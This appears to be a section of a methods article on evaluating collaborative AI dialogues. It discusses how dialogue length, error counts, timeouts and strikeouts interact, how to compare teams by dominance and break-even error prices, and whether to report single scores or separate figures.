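| Maze, Davidson and colleagues | Messages | Failed routes | 50 turns | Included | Most failures were of ordinary length |
| Simulated home, Liu and colleagues | Tokens per step | Wrong grabs, failed handovers | Steps | Included | More discussion reduced failed handovers for one model but not its failures |

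### Why the measures disagree

A solver that ignores its partner can have a short dialogue with many errors, as R1-OneVision did on the wire panel. To test for this, an evaluator could give the solver instructions meant for a different puzzle. If its errors hardly increase, it wasn't using the instructions.

A team can also keep either number low by getting nothing done, like the random solver at the cash machine. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) count messages per accepted trade in a trading game. One group of Llama 4 agents scored zero, the best possible value, but accepted no trades. Giving up early can have the same effect. *ToolTurns* (2026) compared nine agents that used software tools during a conversation, with 2,620 dialogues each. Agents that gave up more often tended strongly to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.93), and one agent led on efficiency but trailed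 on success.

Stopping rules can also determine how long a dialogue lasts. A failed *PARLEY* conversation always lasts 30 turns, while a failed COMMA attempt can end at the third mistake. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), pairs of agents acted out counselling sessions. They often kept talking until the program stopped them, despite explicit instructions about length, so the length of a dialogue stopped this way mostly reflects the program's limit.

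The choice of unit for dialogue length matters most when one team puts more into each turn than another. GPT-5's tangram pairs used few turns but many words, and o4-mini used few turns but many tokens. Evaluators should report the instructions they gave the models as well as the unit, because Zeng and colleagues cut GPT-5.5's word count by 76% by changing only the prompt.

Harder tasks tend to increase both dialogue length and errors, so a team can look worse just because its tasks were harder. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, reduce this problem by scoring each model only on tasks it can solve alone when it has all the facts. This gives each model a different set of tasks, but the ranking changed little when they estimated the missing results and scored every model on the same set. The method doesn't control for how much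 dialogue a task needs, which may vary widely even among tasks a model can solve alone.

Finally, checking can lengthen a dialogue and expose mistakes while improving the result. Agent A's confirmation questions probably did this for train travellers, and corrections may have done the same in the simulated home. *PARLEY*'s verification errors were more common in successful conversations, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers controlled for the task and other errors.

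### Joint distributions

Average error count and average dialogue length don't show whether the errors happened in the long dialogues or the short ones. For example, two teams that each complete ten puzzles could both average one error and eight turns per puzzle, even if one team made most of its errors in long dialogues and the other made most of them in short ones.

| | Short dialogues (4 turns) | Long dialogues (12 turns) |
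|---|---|---|
| Team A | 5 attempts, no errors | 5 attempts, 2 errors each |
| Team B | 5 attempts, 2 errors each | 5 attempts, no errors |

Team A talks more when things go wrong, perhaps because it is repairing its mistakes. Team B makes its mistakes when it hurries. Telling both teams to slow down might help Team B but would probably do little for Team A.

With real data, an evaluator can plot each attempt as a point, with length on one axis and errors on the other, and use different symbols for successes, strikeouts and timeouts. Each task needs its own plot, because mixing easy and hard puzzles could make any team look like Team A. A plot for COMMA's memory puzzle would also show directly that most of the human solver's failures were timeouts, which readers can only infer from the published averages.

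### Success, strikeout and timeout as competing outcomes

A pair that strikes out can no longer succeed or time out, so the three outcomes are competing events. An evaluator can track each outcome by its cumulative incidence, the share of all attempts that have ended that way by a given turn.

In an invented example, 20 pairs attempt a puzzle with a limit of four solver turns and three mistakes. The solver can take several actions in one turn, so it can fail on its first turn by reaching the mistake limit.

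| Turn | Pairs still playing at the start | Succeed this turn | Strike out this turn | Succeeded so far | Struck out so far | Still playing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The two pairs still playing after turn 4 time out, so the final shares are 45% success, 45% strikeout and 10% timeout.

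Under the test's rules, 45% of the pairs succeeded. A common mistake is to treat pairs that struck out as if the evaluator had merely lost track of them. The chance of not succeeding would then be 12/16 on turn 2, 8/10 on turn 3 and 3/6 on turn 4. Multiplying these gives 30%, which implies a success rate of 70%. That is the rate to expect if no pair could strike out and those that did would otherwise have done as well as the rest.

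Sometimes the evaluator really does lose sight of a pair, for example when a server crashes. The increase in cumulative success on each turn is then:

Increase = *S* × *d* / *n*

*S* is the estimated share of pairs still playing at the start of the turn, *n* is the number of pairs the evaluator can still observe, and *d* is the number of those that succeed on that turn. On turn 3 of the example, the increase is 50% × 2/10, or 10 percentage points. If two of the ten pairs had crashed just before that turn and two of the other eight had succeeded, the increase would be 50% × 2/8, or 12.5 points. The second calculation assumes that the crashed pairs would have done about as well as the rest, which is false if, for example, dialogues crash because they have become too long for the model to process.

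The final shares of successes, strikeouts and timeouts also limit how much a longer dialogue could help. Suppose a second team succeeds 45% of the time too, but strikes out in 10% of attempts and times out in 45%. If both teams play the first four turns as before, extra turns can raise the first team's success rate to at most 55% and the second team's to at most 90%.

The bomb game shows how relaxing one limit can raise the share of failures caused by the other. When Parekh and colleagues paused the clock while models generated text, strikeouts rose from 34% to half of the models' failures, and from 10% to 67% for GPT-5.2. The models also solved more puzzles with the clock paused, so the higher share doesn't show that they had become more error-prone. Some pairs that would have run out of time probably lasted long enough to make a third mistake.

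Shares of failures can also mislead when teams fail at different rates. The results for the bomb game include human pairs, who timed out in about 53% of their attempts to disarm a bomb and struck out in 19%. With the clock running, the models timed out in 66% of theirs and struck out in 34%. Yet timeouts made up a larger share of the human pairs' failures (74%, against 66% for the models), because the human pairs succeeded in 28% of their attempts and the models in none. Parekh and colleagues also warn against interpreting timeouts alone, since a timeout can result from a hard puzzle, slow text generation or too much talk.

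*PARLEY* has no strikeouts, so one curve is enough: the share of conversations that have succeeded by each turn. Its published percentages imply that about 37% had succeeded before turn 12, 51% before turn 20 and 60.5% by turn 30. This curve includes the failed conversations, which the average length of successful conversations leaves out, and it doesn't require inventing a length for them.

### Dominance and the break-even price

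One team dominates another if it does at least as well on both errors and length, and better on at least one of them. The teams should have the same tasks and limits. The evaluator must also compare success rates, because a team that says and does nothing has zero errors and zero turns, so no other team could dominate it on those two measures.

Dominance can change with experience. In Zeng and colleagues' basket task, neither the human pairs nor the AI pairs dominated in the first round, but the human pairs did by the fourth.

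When there are many teams to compare, a graph can show which ones to rule out. Wu and colleagues plot each model's teamwork score against the cost of running the whole evaluation, and draw a line, called the Pareto frontier, through the models that no cheaper model beats. A buyer who cares only about score and cost can ignore every model off the line, but the graph doesn't show which model on the line to choose.

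That choice requires a price for errors. Suppose a careful team averages 0.5 errors and 12 turns, a hasty team averages 1.5 errors and 6 turns, and both succeed equally often. If an error costs as much as *p* turns, the careful team costs 12 + 0.5*p* and the hasty team costs 6 + 1.5*p*. The careful team is cheaper only if *p* is greater than 6. In general, the break-even price is:

*p* = (extra turns of the careful team) / (extra errors of the hasty team)

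| Price of an error | Careful team's cost | Hasty team's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 13 | 9 |
| 6 turns | 15 | 15 |
| 10 turns | 17 | 21 |

COMMA's wire panel is a real example, since the human solver and o4-mini both succeeded almost every time. The human averaged 1.01 more turns and 0.22 fewer mistakes than o4-mini, so the two break even if each mistake counts as about 4.6 turns. Some published lengths seem to be one turn too low, but that wouldn't affect this comparison if both solvers' lengths were off by the same amount. The small number of attempts is a bigger problem, because moving the difference in mistakes up or down by one standard error puts the break-even value anywhere from about 3 to 13 turns.

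How much an error should count depends heavily on whether the team can undo it. Suppose the careful and hasty teams are sorting photographs into folders. If someone puts a photograph in the wrong folder, the partners can notice and move it back. The turns this takes already count toward the dialogue length, so *p* should include only the remaining harm, which may be close to zero. In that case, the hasty team is the better choice.

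Now suppose the teams are deciding which photographs to delete permanently. Losing the only copy of a wedding picture could easily matter more than a hundred turns of conversation, so the careful team is better. Here the evaluator could also set a maximum error rate and compare dialogue lengths only among the teams that stay within it.

The average number of errors may also be the wrong measure when errors are permanent. Two teams could both average 0.5 errors per attempt, one by making a single error in half of its attempts and the other by making five errors in a tenth of them. If a single error ruins the job, the first team ruins 50% of its jobs and the second ruins 10%. If each lost photograph matters equally, the two teams do the same amount of damage.

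### How much the partners had to say

An evaluator can't tell whether 20 words is too many or too few without knowing what the partners had to tell each other. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) compared AI agents' communication with what small, artificial tasks theoretically require. They distinguish three requirements for good communication: sufficiency, selection and utilization.

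Sufficiency is whether the messages can carry the necessary information at all. Suppose one agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which was delivered. Both types are equally likely. If each agent reports only the probability that the connectors match, both will report 50% whatever they have seen. Repeating those reports for a hundred turns wouldn't help, but the agents can settle the question immediately if each names the connector it knows about.

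Chu and Shen measure the information lost in this way as:

Loss = *H*(*Y* | *S*, *P*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*)

*Y* is the correct answer, *S* is what all the agents know, *P* is their exact probability reports and *U* is all of their private evidence. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The probability reports leave one bit of uncertainty about the connectors, as much as in a fair coin toss, while the evidence itself leaves none, so the loss is one bit.

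In a harder version, the product also had to meet requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probability reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications did so in all 60. Two of the three models tested reported every probability correctly, so their errors came entirely from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

Selection is whether the sender picks out the relevant facts. In a lookup task, one agent has an error code and the other has a manual that gives a yes-or-no decision for each code. With 64 codes, the agent with the manual needs to send about 64 bits if it doesn't know which code matters. If the other agent sends the code first, the code takes six bits and the answer takes one. An extra turn can therefore greatly reduce the text needed.

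Chu and Shen tested this with manuals of 16 and 64 entries and a limit of 64 tokens for all messages. When the agent with the code spoke first, two Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly. When a fixed rule sent as many entries as would fit, the models answered 74 correctly. The entries sent included the relevant one in only 29 cases, so the model often had to guess. When the models chose the entries themselves, they sent fewer than would fit and included the relevant one even less often.

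Asking first had no advantage when the manual was written in a more compact code. In hexadecimal, one character can represent four decisions, so the whole manual fitted within the limit, and the larger Qwen model answered all 50 questions it received in this format. The minimum length therefore depends on the code the partners use as well as the facts they need.

Utilization is whether the recipient uses the information correctly. The larger Qwen model received the whole 1,024-entry manual in hexadecimal but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. Given the same messages and more room for private reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly, so the length and content of the messages could not explain the three errors.

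Private reasoning can also make a short exchange require a lot of processing. In the 64-token test, asking first used an average of 28 message tokens, compared with 61 for sending part of the manual, but it took three model calls instead of one. For the larger Qwen model, total processing rose from 4,680 tokens to 12,203.

These minimums can be exact because Chu and Shen designed the tasks and gave the messages a rigid format. In ordinary conversation, the minimum also depends on what the partners already know, as o4-mini's short dialogues about skin lesions suggest.

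Evaluators of other tasks can still list the facts that must reach the partner who acts, and check which ones did. On the four-wire panel from the first section, the expert needs the colours and the last digit of the serial number. If the digit never arrives, the dialogue was too short, even if the solver guesses correctly. If both facts arrive and the solver still cuts the wrong wire, one of the partners used them wrongly. If a pair takes 60 words to do what another does in 20, the evaluator can see whether the extra 40 were useful checks or repetition.

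### One score or separate figures

A single score is useful for choosing a team and for training agents, which requires one number as the reward. It also prevents evaluators from highlighting whichever measure favours their own system. But any single score depends on a decision about how much weight to give length and errors, and that decision may be hard to see.

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides success by the number of tokens in the agents' messages. In one task, five agents with private calendars must find a 20-minute meeting slot. The table shows two versions of a DeepSeek team on the easier calendars.

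| Team | Success rate | Message tokens | Success points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a structured memory | 45% | 507 | 88.77 |
| With the same memory and rules for negotiating | 74% | 840 | 88.10 |

The team that fails more than half the time has the slightly higher efficiency score. The other team uses 333 more tokens per attempt and succeeds 29 percentage points more often, or about 1,150 extra tokens for each additional meeting. Most people would accept that much extra text to get a meeting scheduled. The ratio also leaves out private reasoning, so it can't be used to tell which team costs less to run.

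COMMA's efficiency score counts reasoning, but its ranking of agents depends on an arbitrary constant, the 1,000 tokens per puzzle at which an agent's conciseness falls to one half. If the constant were 10,000, o4-mini's score would rise from 0.15 to about 0.51, well above the random solver's 0.32. PARADISE takes its weights from users' ratings instead, but those weights may not suit another system.

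Averages over several skills have the same weakness. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both average about 76.5 out of 100 across the eight kinds of teamwork that Wu and colleagues tested. Astra scored 94 to Argon's 67 for keeping a team on track, but 84 to Argon's 98 for taking over a weaker model's flawed work. Someone who needs an agent to take over unfinished work would learn little from the average.

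Chen and colleagues report earnings and messages per trade separately. In their trading game, GPT-5.5 agents with two sets of instructions earned the same average amount, 335, but one group sent 1.33 messages per accepted trade and the other sent 0.17. A combined score could have shown that one group did better, but not that both earned the same amount.

The case for separate figures is stronger for published benchmarks, because readers can combine separate figures but can't recover them from a single score. An evaluator who also wants a ranking can add the costs openly:

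Cost = turns + *p* × errors + *f* × failures

Here *p* is the weight of an error and *f* the weight of a failed attempt, both measured in turns. The evaluator can publish the ranking for several values of each. If the same team comes first at every plausible value, the choice of weights doesn't matter. If the order changes, readers can use the weights that fit their own task.
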